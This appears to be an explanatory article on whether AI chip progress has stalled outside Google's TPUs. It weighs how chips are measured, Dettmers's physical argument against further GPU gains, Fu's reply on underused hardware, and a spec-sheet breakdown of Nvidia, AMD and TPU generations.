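# Has progress in AI chips stalled outside Google's TPUs?

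## What "stalled" could mean and how chips are compared

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and running it means repeatedly multiplying large tables of weights by other tables of numbers. An accelerator does many thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor works through a program a few steps at a time. This is why every leading chatbot and image generator runs on accelerators.

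Some observers say that AI chips have stopped improving in any way that matters, or that only Google's are still improving. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "improving", because the industry uses competing measures, and the same chip can look like a breakthrough on one and a disappointment on another.

### Who makes accelerators

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. Its accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which once mainly drew images for video games. Its recent generations are Hopper (including the H100, from 2022), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin, which reached customers in 2026. AMD sells competing GPUs. Amazon designs Trainium, Microsoft designs Maia, and Huawei designs the Ascend line in China. Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the first of which Google Cloud dates to 2015. The recent TPU generations are v5p, v6e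 (Trillium), v7 (Ironwood) and the pair 8t and 8i.

According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them from Nvidia. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, while Huawei relies on a separate supply chain because American export controls cut it off from TSMC. If progress stalled because TSMC could not make transistors any smaller, Google's TPUs would therefore be held back as much as Nvidia's GPUs.

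### Training and inference

Accelerators do two kinds of work. The first is training, in which a model processes text in fragments called tokens, predicts what comes next, and has its weights adjusted after each batch to reduce its errors. Each token takes about six operations per weight, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustment. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a total known as its training compute. Thousands of chips share the job and must constantly exchange results.

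Developers can also train a better model with the same compute by finding better methods. Algorithmic progress is the reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a laboratory is held back mostly by a lack of better methods, new ideas will help it more than faster chips will. Economists would call the binding constraint the input whose increase would speed progress most at the present margin.

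Inference means running a trained model. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token at a time. It has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. A chip can be excellent for training and mediocre for inference, or the reverse.

### The yardsticks

The usual headline figure is peak FLOP/s, the maximum number of arithmetic operations per second on the data sheet. It means little without the number format, which sets how many bits each number uses. A 16-bit format can distinguish 65,536 values, an 8-bit format (FP8) 256 and a 4-bit format (FP4) only 16. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding but faster arithmetic, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput. The gain can be larger when a new format comes with new circuits.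 Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated from limited data that 16-bit arithmetic on specialized units ran about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Comparing two invented chips shows how much the result depends on the measure used. The old chip has one compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. It draws 500 watts, costs $20,000 and supports number formats as small as 8 bits. The new chip has two dies in a single package, draws 800 watts, costs $40,000 and also supports 4-bit arithmetic. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

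| Yardstick | Old chip | New chip | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 4-bit on the new chip against 16-bit on the old | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 |
| Peak, narrowest format of each | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Peak, 16-bit on both | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Peak, 16-bit, per compute die | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total Processing Performance | 16,000 | 32,000 | 2 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 240 GB | 3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 6 TB/s | 2 |
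| Peak, 16-bit, per watt | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Peak, 16-bit, per $1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The same chip could truthfully be described as eight times faster than an older one or no faster, depending on how the two are compared. This problem affects claims about real chips, such as "Huang's law", the observation, named after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, that GPU performance for AI grows very fast. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) objects that Huang's law compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which yields nearly double the rate of progress that the paper finds.

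Chip counts also depend on what is counted as a chip. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, points out that Huang argued in 2025 for using "GPU" to mean a compute die instead of a package. By that definition, one planned Rubin rack has 576 GPUs in 144 packages.

Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure used in American export rules, removes the effect of the number format. It multiplies peak operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its bits scores the same. The new chip in the table scores 32,000 at 16, 8 or 4 bits. TPP still counts the full speed of a second die.

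Memory has two main measures. Capacity is how much data fits in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the compute die, and bandwidth is how fast the chip can read it. Suppose a model has 60 billion weights at 8 bits each, or 60 GB. The old chip needs 20 milliseconds to read them all, so it can write at most 50 tokens per second for a single user. The arithmetic for each token takes about 0.06 milliseconds, and for the rest of the time the arithmetic units sit idle. Giving this chip eight times the peak FLOP/s would make almost no difference to that user, while doubling its bandwidth would double the speed. (Operators get around some of this by serving many users with each pass through the weights.)

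Chips can also be compared on memory latency, the delay before requested data start to arrive. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says that GPU memory bandwidth rises roughly two to three times per generation but that memory latency has not improved at all. "Stalled" is accurate on this one measure, which matters most to services that need extremely fast answers.

Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 of the old chips would finish the training run described above in about 17 days. If the new chips reach only 30 percent, because their memory and links cannot supply data fast enough for the faster arithmetic units, 10,000 of them would take about 12 days. Doubling the peak speed therefore makes training only about 1.5 times as fast. Low utilization also leaves room to improve performance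 without new hardware. Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, argues that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have, according to the company's *Research POV* (2025).

Performance per watt matters because data centers run short of electricity. Price-performance, or computing performance per dollar of purchase price, is closer to what a buyer cares about, but it depends on pricing as well as engineering. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which means customers pay about four dollars for every dollar the products cost Nvidia. Google does not pay itself such a markup on TPUs, so SemiAnalysis calculates separate costs for Google and for an outside customer. Both are total costs of ownership, which add running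 expenses such as electricity to the price of the hardware.

Some measures apply to whole systems. A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links so fast that they can serve one model almost as a single chip. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 chips this way, and Google's equivalent is the TPU pod. Seventy-two of the hypothetical new chips would hold about 17 TB, enough for a model whose weights take up 10 TB. A server with eight of them would hold less than 2 TB, so an operator would have to split the model across several servers, with slower connections between them.

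Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100s. That was about 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the capacity. But H100-equivalents measure arithmetic and can miss improvements elsewhere in the system. Epoch AI's newer Inference Performance Index also includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6 times.

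The broadest measure is cost per token, which reflects the chips, the links between them and the software. When Nvidia launched Rubin, it claimed up to ten times lower cost per token than Blackwell (IT-Online, *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin*, 2026), but this is the company's own best-case figure. Outside test results also depend on the settings used. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Ironwood gave up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 when all three ran the same open model in FP8. Nvidia's chips can also compute in 4-bit formats, so a customer willing to use FP4 would need a different comparison.

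### Five readings of "stalled"

Hardly anyone seems to have argued in print that hardware has stalled everywhere except in TPUs. The claim combines two separate arguments. Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that, for physical reasons, GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully, and Nesov argues that Google can for now link more memory into one scale-up domain than Nvidia can. The two arguments fit together badly, because Dettmers bases his on the difficulty of moving data across silicon, which also affects TPUs, and Google could lead in linking chips even if every company's chips were improving quickly.

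Literally, "stalled" means that a new chip does the same work no faster than its predecessor. The fair test is to run the same model on both chips in the same number format. Flat results over several generations would support the claim that progress has stalled in this sense. Sales are weaker evidence. According to Nvidia, as reported in Observer, the first production shipments of Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that much for a chip no better than the last, although during a shortage they buy much of what is available. No prominent writer claims that chips have stalled in this literal sense. Even Dettmers accepts that every generation of GPUs so far has been better than the one before.

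He holds that the recent gains came from features the industry can add only once, such as narrower number formats. A broader version of this argument adds that chips look faster because designers put more silicon into each package. That version would be stronger if 16-bit speed per compute die had stayed flat while advertised speeds rose, and weaker if it had grown. Parts of the argument have wide support. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) describes smaller transistors as insufficient on their own to meet demand and attributes part of the gains to packaging and number formats. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink formats below the present 8 or 4 bits. Still, if a model works as well at 4 bits as at 16, the added speed is as useful to its owner as speed from any other source. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about future gains than about the chips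 already in use.

"Stalled" could instead mean that new chips give no more computing per dollar or per watt. Dettmers makes this claim too, and says performance per cost peaked around 2018, but Epoch AI says computing per dollar has improved with each generation. Prices and power ratings can settle the question if the number format stays fixed. Flat performance per dollar could mean either that engineers had run out of improvements or that Nvidia had raised its prices as much as its chips had improved. Performance per watt is a better test of the engineering because it doesn't depend on price.

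It is also possible that better chips exist but too few reach the laboratories. Epoch AI takes roughly this view, noting that leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. Long waits and rising rents would support this view, while idle chips or falling rents would undermine it. Rents currently point to scarcity. Customers who renewed multiyear rentals of old Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, and rents for the newer B300 have risen by more than 60 percent since its introduction, according to Nvidia's figures in Observer. The rise in both matters because higher rents on Hopper alone might have meant that newer chips offered little extra.

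Chips also take time to install after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had roughly 20 to 30 percent of the total. A laboratory that is among the last to receive new chips may see little improvement in its own hardware for a year or more. That would constrain the laboratory, but it would not show that chips had stopped improving.

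The last reading, whose main proponent is Nesov, is that only Google can link enough chips to serve the very largest models efficiently. Evidence for it would be a model too big for one Nvidia rack that runs markedly faster or more cheaply on a TPU pod. The reading would fail if Nvidia's customers served models of the same size at similar speed and cost, and it would matter much less if models of that size turned out not to be worth building. Someone can rate TPUs highly without accepting this reading. SemiAnalysis, for example, has long rated them among the best systems in the world, but "neck and neck" with Nvidia's. Any TPU advantage would also extend beyond Google's own laboratory, because Google now sells TPUs to others. Shan and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Oracle among the customers.

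## The physical argument that chips can no longer improve much

Tim Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who specializes in running models with fewer bits per number. In a December 2025 essay, he argues mainly against the idea of artificial general intelligence, but much of his argument rests on the claim that the industry has already produced its last generation of significantly better GPUs.

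### The steps of the argument

Dettmers starts from the premise that computing requires bringing data together in one place and then combining them. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient, but they help far less with moving data, which still have to cross the chip or come in from outside it. His example is caches, the on-chip memory that keeps data close to the arithmetic units. Large caches are slower than small ones built with the same technology because more of their contents lie far away. He says a company could therefore quite easily build a chip with an enormous peak FLOP/s, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to make full use of it.

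He says GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and then kept improving through one-off features: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time), HBM, a unit that copies blocks of data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic. Designers cannot repeat the reduction from 16 bits to 4.

Only price data can settle whether 2018 is the right year, but HBM doesn't fit the list well. AMD's first GPU with HBM dates from 2015 and Nvidia's from 2016, according to Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing. HBM also brought more than one improvement. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists six generations of it, over which the bandwidth of a single stack rose from 128 GB/s in 2013 to 2,048 GB/s in 2026. Dettmers partly agrees. He expects more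 speed from better HBM and lower costs from better packaging, but no other significant improvement.

Engineers can also still improve racks by linking chips better and moving the key-value cache more efficiently. This cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip reads again for each new token. Dettmers thinks these gains will run out in 2026 or 2027. Faster links can bring a large gain once, as the example of DeepSeek-V3 shows. This model consists of many "experts" on different chips, so every token has to travel between chips at each layer. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek calculate that network links of 50 GB/s would give the model a theoretical limit of about 67 tokens per second for each user. The 900 GB/s links of an Nvidia NVL72 rack would raise that theoretical limit to about 1,200. After a jump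 of that size, communication is no longer the main cause of delay, so a further increase in link speed would help much less.

The last step in the argument concerns the cost of better models. OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times the training compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text, by about 11 percent, according to Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*. Each further 11 percent reduction takes another tenfold increase. Dettmers argues that laboratories could afford this as long as GPUs also improved exponentially, but that without better chips they must cover the whole increase by spending more. He therefore expects scaling to continue for one or two more years.

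Dettmers does not exempt TPUs from his argument, and he adds "or the equivalent" when he uses Nvidia's names for features. TPUs show the same imbalance between arithmetic and memory. From v2 to v7, their peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold and their memory bandwidth 12-fold, according to a table in *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (January 2026), a set of slides by the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy. Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, say that GPUs and TPUs share the memory problem.

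### Fetching a number costs more than multiplying it

The physics behind the argument is sound. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects estimates of the energy used to compute and to move data. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6 picojoules, and reading one bit from DRAM, the kind of memory inside an HBM stack, takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes around 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as using it in one operation.

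Chips save most of this energy by reusing each number many times after fetching it. In training, a chip can apply the same weight to a large batch of tokens. By these estimates, arithmetic uses more energy than fetching when each number is used in more than about 530 operations. Inference for a single user doesn't allow this reuse, so Dettmers's argument is much stronger there than in training.

Dettmers also overstates one detail when he says that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The delay along a plain wire does grow that way, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length, but in the formula that Ho and colleagues use, energy grows only in proportion to length. The more important fact for his argument is that the capacitance of a centimeter of on-chip wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, so making transistors smaller does not reduce the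 energy needed to send a signal along it.

The result is a widening gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Bandwidth still doubled about every two and a half years, so it did not stall.

The price and density of memory are better grounds for pessimism. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks of denser memory are harder to make. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory per gigabyte roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. DRAM density is also growing more slowly. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a DRAM die every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase, which began in 2014, will take more than ten years.

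### Smaller transistors and on-chip memory

Transistors are still shrinking, but much more slowly than they used to. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, an essay reviewing predictions made in 2021, estimates that the densest chips now on sale pack transistors only about 35 percent more densely than Apple's M1 processor of 2020. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, would have increased density more than fivefold over the same period.

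SRAM, the memory inside the chip itself, has done worse. The essay cites the trade site WikiChip Fuse, which found that an SRAM cell in TSMC's N3E process is the same size as one in N5, the generation before. For the next generation, TSMC and Intel claim an improvement of just under 20 percent. If SRAM does not shrink, doubling the amount on a chip takes twice the area and leaves less room for arithmetic. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq once tried to do without external memory by filling very large chips with SRAM. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew it and that both companies had to add DRAM.

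Dettmers goes further and says that memory already takes up almost all of a chip, and that arithmetic units are trivial by comparison. That looks too strong. In TPU v2, memory took up 44 percent of the silicon and arithmetic 39 percent, according to a breakdown in Hennessy's slides, though the chip dates from 2017 and the split may have changed since.

The essay concludes that the evidence favors the view that Moore's law is in trouble, but notes that arithmetic circuits are still getting smaller. An industry roadmap has delayed its target for 8-nanometer wiring features from 2028 to 2033, partly because, according to the roadmap, manufacturers found other ways to fit more onto a chip, such as moving the power wiring to the back. The delay could mean either that shrinking has reached a limit or that companies keep finding easier options.

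Asterisk reported in 2023 that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and had since risen. A new process can therefore put more transistors on a chip without making each one cheaper. This part of Dettmers's case is about cost, so it doesn't depend on a physical limit.

### Die size and heat

Designers cannot make up for the slow shrinking of transistors by making the die much bigger. Lithography machines print a chip's pattern onto silicon one rectangle at a time, and standard machines can print a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. The H100's die, at 814 square millimeters, already fills about 95 percent of that area.

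Chipmakers get around this limit by joining several dies in one package. Nvidia does this, and Hennessy's table lists the same approach as what is new in TPU v7, though he calls the dies chiplets. Cerebras goes further and makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. But a second die needs about as much silicon and power as the first, so it can double the package's speed without improving speed per watt or per dollar.

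All that power turns into heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 86 watts per square centimeter if nearly all of it ends up in the compute die. A 1,500-watt kitchen hotplate 18 centimeters across gives off about 6 watts per square centimeter. For decades engineers limited heat by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, but that method had largely stopped working by the mid-2000s, and clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as Asterisk notes. Better cooling helps, and Google switched to water cooling with TPU v3. Hennessy's slides describe peak FLOP/s as the easiest to keep increasing and FLOP/s per watt as lagging behind.

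### Why 4 bits is close to the end

The savings from narrower formats get smaller with each step, because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. By the estimates of Ho and colleagues, a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors and a 4-bit one about 300, a saving of 4,500. Going from 4 bits to 2 would save only about 225 more. The rest of the chip would stay much the same size, because it must still add up thousands of products in a format with more bits. Zhao and colleagues want more precision in these running totals, because they found that the 8-bit circuits in Nvidia's Hopper chips keep too few bits in them, which makes the training of large models less stable.

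Very short numbers also need longer numbers, called scaling factors, to set their range. If each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, that adds half a bit per number, which is an eighth more storage for a 4-bit format and a quarter more for a 2-bit one. Smaller groups would preserve more accuracy but need more scaling factors. Dettmers, whose own research compared such formats, expects any further change either to save memory but slow arithmetic, or to speed up arithmetic but use more memory.

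Evidence from Nvidia suggests that 4 bits works well, though with little margin. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the company's NVFP4 format is 1.9 times as fast as FP8 in training and up to three times as fast in inference. In NVFP4, DeepSeek-R1 scored within a point or two of its FP8 results on the tests listed. These are the vendor's own figures. A rival 4-bit format, MXFP4, needed 36 percent more training data to reach the same loss as NVFP4. If both formats ran at the same speed, the extra data would cut the 1.9-fold training gain to about 1.4-fold for MXFP4. Since small details of a format matter this much at 4 bits, 3 or 2 bits seem unlikely to bring another easy doubling.

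### What physics forbids and what it makes dearer

Physics does limit how little energy computing can use, because a transistor that switches with too little energy flips at random from heat alone. Ho and colleagues put the minimum for reliable switching at no more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, while today's logic gates use at least 250 times as much. After adding the energy used by wires, they estimate that chips of the present type could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. GPU energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 20 years.

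But this estimate favors the optimists, because it counts the short wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out most of the energy for trips to external memory, which is the energy use that worries Dettmers. It also doesn't cover whether anyone can manufacture such chips at a reasonable price. However, Ho and colleagues exclude optical, analog and reversible computers, as well as chips that calculate inside their memory, so a different kind of machine might exceed the limit.

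No law of physics fixes the distance between memory and arithmetic either. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, HBM4 delivers about ten times as much data per watt as ordinary DDR5 memory. Putting some arithmetic circuits into the base of an HBM stack could cut the power by another factor of two or three, because the data would travel a shorter distance. Stacks of flash memory could hold ten times as much as HBM at similar reading speed, but they are slow to start a read and wear out if rewritten constantly. They would suit weights, which do not change during inference, but not the key-value cache. All of these options have drawbacks; stacked chips, for instance, are harder to cool because they have less surface area for their volume. Dettmers argues well that further progress is expensive, but his argument that it is over is weaker.

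A similar argument from 2023 gives another reason for caution. Asterisk described a scenario in which limited memory bandwidth delayed GPT-5 until 2040. OpenAI released a model of that name in 2025, though the name is weak evidence of how much computing went into it, and the scenario was one of several that Asterisk offered. Asterisk also warned that heat might make HBM stacks of more than 12 layers infeasible, but Ma and Patterson's table lists 16 for the two latest generations. Asterisk was partly right that bandwidth grows slowly. In the same table, maximum bandwidth per package rises fourfold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, but Rubin has two compute dies, so bandwidth per die only doubles, which is almost exactly the pace Asterisk assumed.

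Computing could also become cheaper even if energy efficiency never improved again. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an H100 cost about $30,000 to buy and $3,000 in electricity over five years. Falling hardware prices alone could therefore reduce the total by a factor of 11 at most.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu of Together AI answered Dettmers a week later. According to Together AI's summary of his post, the best training runs, including DeepSeek-V3, often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak FLOP/s, and inference often uses less than 10 percent. He expects large gains from better software and from training in 4 bits. He also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because labs trained them on older chips and the newest clusters of 100,000 or more chips had yet to show results.

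The 20 percent figure is about right if utilization is measured against the chip's 8-bit peak. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's training reached 39 to 44 percent of the 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts certain operations. But the training run used 8-bit arithmetic where it could, and the 8-bit peak is twice as high, so utilization against that peak was 19 to 22 percent.

Better software could use only some of the remaining 80 percent. DeepSeek's chips sat idle for about 10 percent of each training step because one group had to wait for another, and engineers had set aside up to 20 of the processing blocks on each chip to handle communication. Better scheduling or separate communication hardware could recover part of this. But arithmetic units also sit idle because memory cannot supply them with data fast enough, which is Dettmers's complaint. The hypothetical old chip,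 which spent nearly all its time reading weights, has a utilization of 0.3 percent when it serves one user. Faster arithmetic code would not help at all in such cases, because the low utilization is caused by slow memory.

Software can still help by reducing the amount of data to move. Zhao and colleagues compressed DeepSeek-V3's key-value cache to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Having the model predict a further token ahead and then check the prediction made generation 1.8 times as fast. Newer evidence also supports Fu. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report that DeepSeek V4 became significantly faster in the weeks after its release, too soon for a new generation of chips to be the cause.

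Laboratories can make each of these gains only once, and growing demand would soon absorb them. Asterisk put the best utilization seen on Nvidia's A100 at about 60 percent. Going from 20 to 60 percent would triple the useful output of existing chips, and even reaching 100 percent would only multiply it by five. Hennessy's slides show demand for computing growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threefold gain would cover about ten months of growth, and a fivefold gain about fourteen. Training in 4 bits might add another half a year, if Nvidia's 1.9-fold figure holds in practice.

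Fu therefore has a good answer to the claim that AI is about to run out of computing power, but he does not show that chips will keep improving. Both men could be right. The notes to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), in which they debated each other, describe the disagreement similarly, with Dettmers discussing the physical constraints on moving data and Fu discussing performance that existing systems leave unused. They can even view the same feature differently, as with four-bit arithmetic. Chip designers have already used this gain, but a laboratory that still trains in 8 or 16 bits has yet to benefit from it.

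### Predictions for 2026 and 2027

Dettmers commits himself to dates, so events can prove him wrong.

| Prediction | Period | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips offer little more performance per dollar in the same number format | Chips released after 2025 | A clear rise in 8-bit or 16-bit performance per dollar |
| Narrower formats bring no further easy gains | From December 2025 | A format below 4 bits that is faster without losing accuracy or using more memory |
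| Rack-level gains run out | 2026 or 2027 | Racks launched after 2027 that again cut the cost of running a given model sharply |
| Further scaling becomes infeasible | By the end of 2027 | Training compute that keeps growing at its earlier pace into 2028 |

The first prediction is the easiest to test, since Rubin and the newest TPUs fall within its period. A large improvement in whole racks during 2026 would not refute Dettmers, because he expects such gains until 2026 or 2027. A chip that is faster only because of better HBM would also fit his account. If TPUs kept getting better per dollar in a fixed format while Nvidia's chips did not improve, the physics of moving data could not explain Nvidia's stall.

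## What the specification sheets show

Dettmers's prediction about performance per dollar depends partly on prices and partly on engineering, and chipmakers publish enough to check the engineering. Their data sheets list a separate peak speed for each format, so anyone can split a new chip's advertised gain into its parts:

total gain = gain from the number format × gain from more dies × gain per die in the same format

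The gain from the format is the new chip's speed in its narrow format divided by its speed in the old chip's format. The gain from dies is the number of compute dies in the new chip divided by the number in the old one. The remaining factor is the gain per die, which should be close to 1 if recent progress came only from narrower formats and more silicon.

### Dense and sparse speeds

Chip makers may list two peak speeds, "dense" and "sparse", and confusing them can double a chip's apparent speed. The dense speed is the ordinary one. The sparse speed is up to twice as high, but it applies only if developers set half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern, which lets some chips skip the multiplications by zero.

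Nvidia's page for the GB200 lists FP4 speeds of 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 720 dense for a rack of 72 GPUs. (A petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second.) For FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic it lists only sparse speeds. Halving those and dividing by 72 gives 5 petaFLOP/s per GPU for FP8 and 2.5 for 16-bit, which match the dense speeds SemiAnalysis lists.

The same confusion affects Rubin. Nvidia lists 50 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for inference and 35 for training, and its footnotes mark the first figure as sparse and the second as dense. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes them as 5 and 3.5 times the speed of Blackwell. The fivefold gain comes from comparing Rubin's sparse speed with Blackwell's dense speed of 10 petaFLOP/s. The gain is 2.5 times when both speeds are sparse and 3.5 times when both are dense.

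AMD's chips present a similar problem. The launch table in Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts* lists the MI355X at 10.1 petaFLOP/s in FP8. HMC-Tech's hardware database entry, *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs*, gives that as the sparse speed and 5.03 petaFLOP/s as the dense speed.

The table below gives dense speeds in petaFLOP/s per packaged chip. "GB200" and "GB300" are the names of modules that combine GPUs with a CPU, but here each name refers to a single GPU. Dashes replace figures that the comparisons below do not use.

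| Chip | Year | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | Compute dies | HBM | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 2,300 W (reported) |
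| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 1.3 | 2.6 | none | 8 | 256 GB | 6 TB/s | – |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 10.1 | 8 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 5 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 8 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | over 2,000 W (reported) |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | – | 4.6 | none | 2 | 192 GB | – | about 1,000 W (estimate) |
| Google TPU 8t | announced 2026 | – | 6.3 (derived) | 12.6 | – | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | – |

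The H100's figures and the GB200's power rating come from *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, an article by the cloud company DataCrunch, which cites Nvidia and SemiAnalysis.

### From the H100 to the GB200

The GB200 performs 10 petaFLOP/s in FP4, about 10.1 times the H100's 16-bit speed. A factor of 4 comes from the format, since the GB200 is four times as fast in FP4 as in 16-bit arithmetic. Another factor of 2 comes from having two compute dies where the H100 has one. Only the remaining factor of 1.26 comes from better dies. In FP8, which both chips support, the GB200 is 2.53 times as fast as the H100, with the same factors of 2 from the second die and 1.26 from better dies.

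Speed per die rose 26 percent between 2022 and 2025, or about 8 percent a year. For this step, the skeptics are largely right that the added speed came from using a second die. The H100's die was already close to the largest printable size, so Nvidia joined two dies rather than making a much larger one.

The power ratings are more favorable to Nvidia. Two H100s would draw 1,400 watts, while the GB200 draws 1,200. The GB200 therefore does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as the H100 in the same number format. Adding a second die could not have produced that gain by itself.

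The GB300, which followed soon afterwards, can run FP4 models faster than the GB200 but is much slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. Nvidia lists 1,080 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4 per rack, 50 percent more than for the GB200. The listed speeds in FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic are unchanged, so a laboratory that trains in 16 bits gained only more memory. The 64-bit speed fell from 2,880 to 100 teraFLOP/s per rack, and the listed speed for 8-bit whole numbers fell from 720 to 24 quadrillion operations per second. Nvidia apparently gave up circuits for those two formats to make room for more 4-bit arithmetic.

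### From the GB200 to Rubin

Rubin's gains are much harder to attribute to extra dies or a change of number format. Like the GB200, Rubin has two compute dies, but it reaches 35 petaFLOP/s in FP4, up from the GB200's 10. Speed per die therefore rose by a factor of 3.5, from 5 to 17.5 petaFLOP/s. It rose by the same factor in FP8, from 2.5 to 8.75 petaFLOP/s.

In 16-bit arithmetic, however, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, apparently because Nvidia changed the balance between formats. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed on the GB200 but multiplies it by 4.4 on Rubin. About four 8-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 16-bit multiplier. Earlier chips got only about half of that advantage, and Rubin gets all of it.

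The 3.5-fold gain is therefore the product of two factors. The first, 1.6, is a general improvement that 16-bit users also get, and Rubin's newer manufacturing process, TSMC's 3-nanometer, probably explains part of it. The second, about 2.2, comes from favoring narrow formats over wide ones.

That second factor looks like the kind of improvement that Dettmers says designers can make only once. Now that 8-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit, the next generation can't easily repeat the step. But this improvement was not on his list, and it reached customers after he had declared the list complete. It also gives anyone whose software already used FP8 or FP4 more speed with no further loss of precision.

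Total Processing Performance, the measure used in American export rules, shows a similar pattern. The GB200 scores 40,000 in every format. Rubin scores 140,000 in FP4 and FP8 but only 64,000 in 16-bit arithmetic. The measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip scores the same in every format only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, and that no longer holds.

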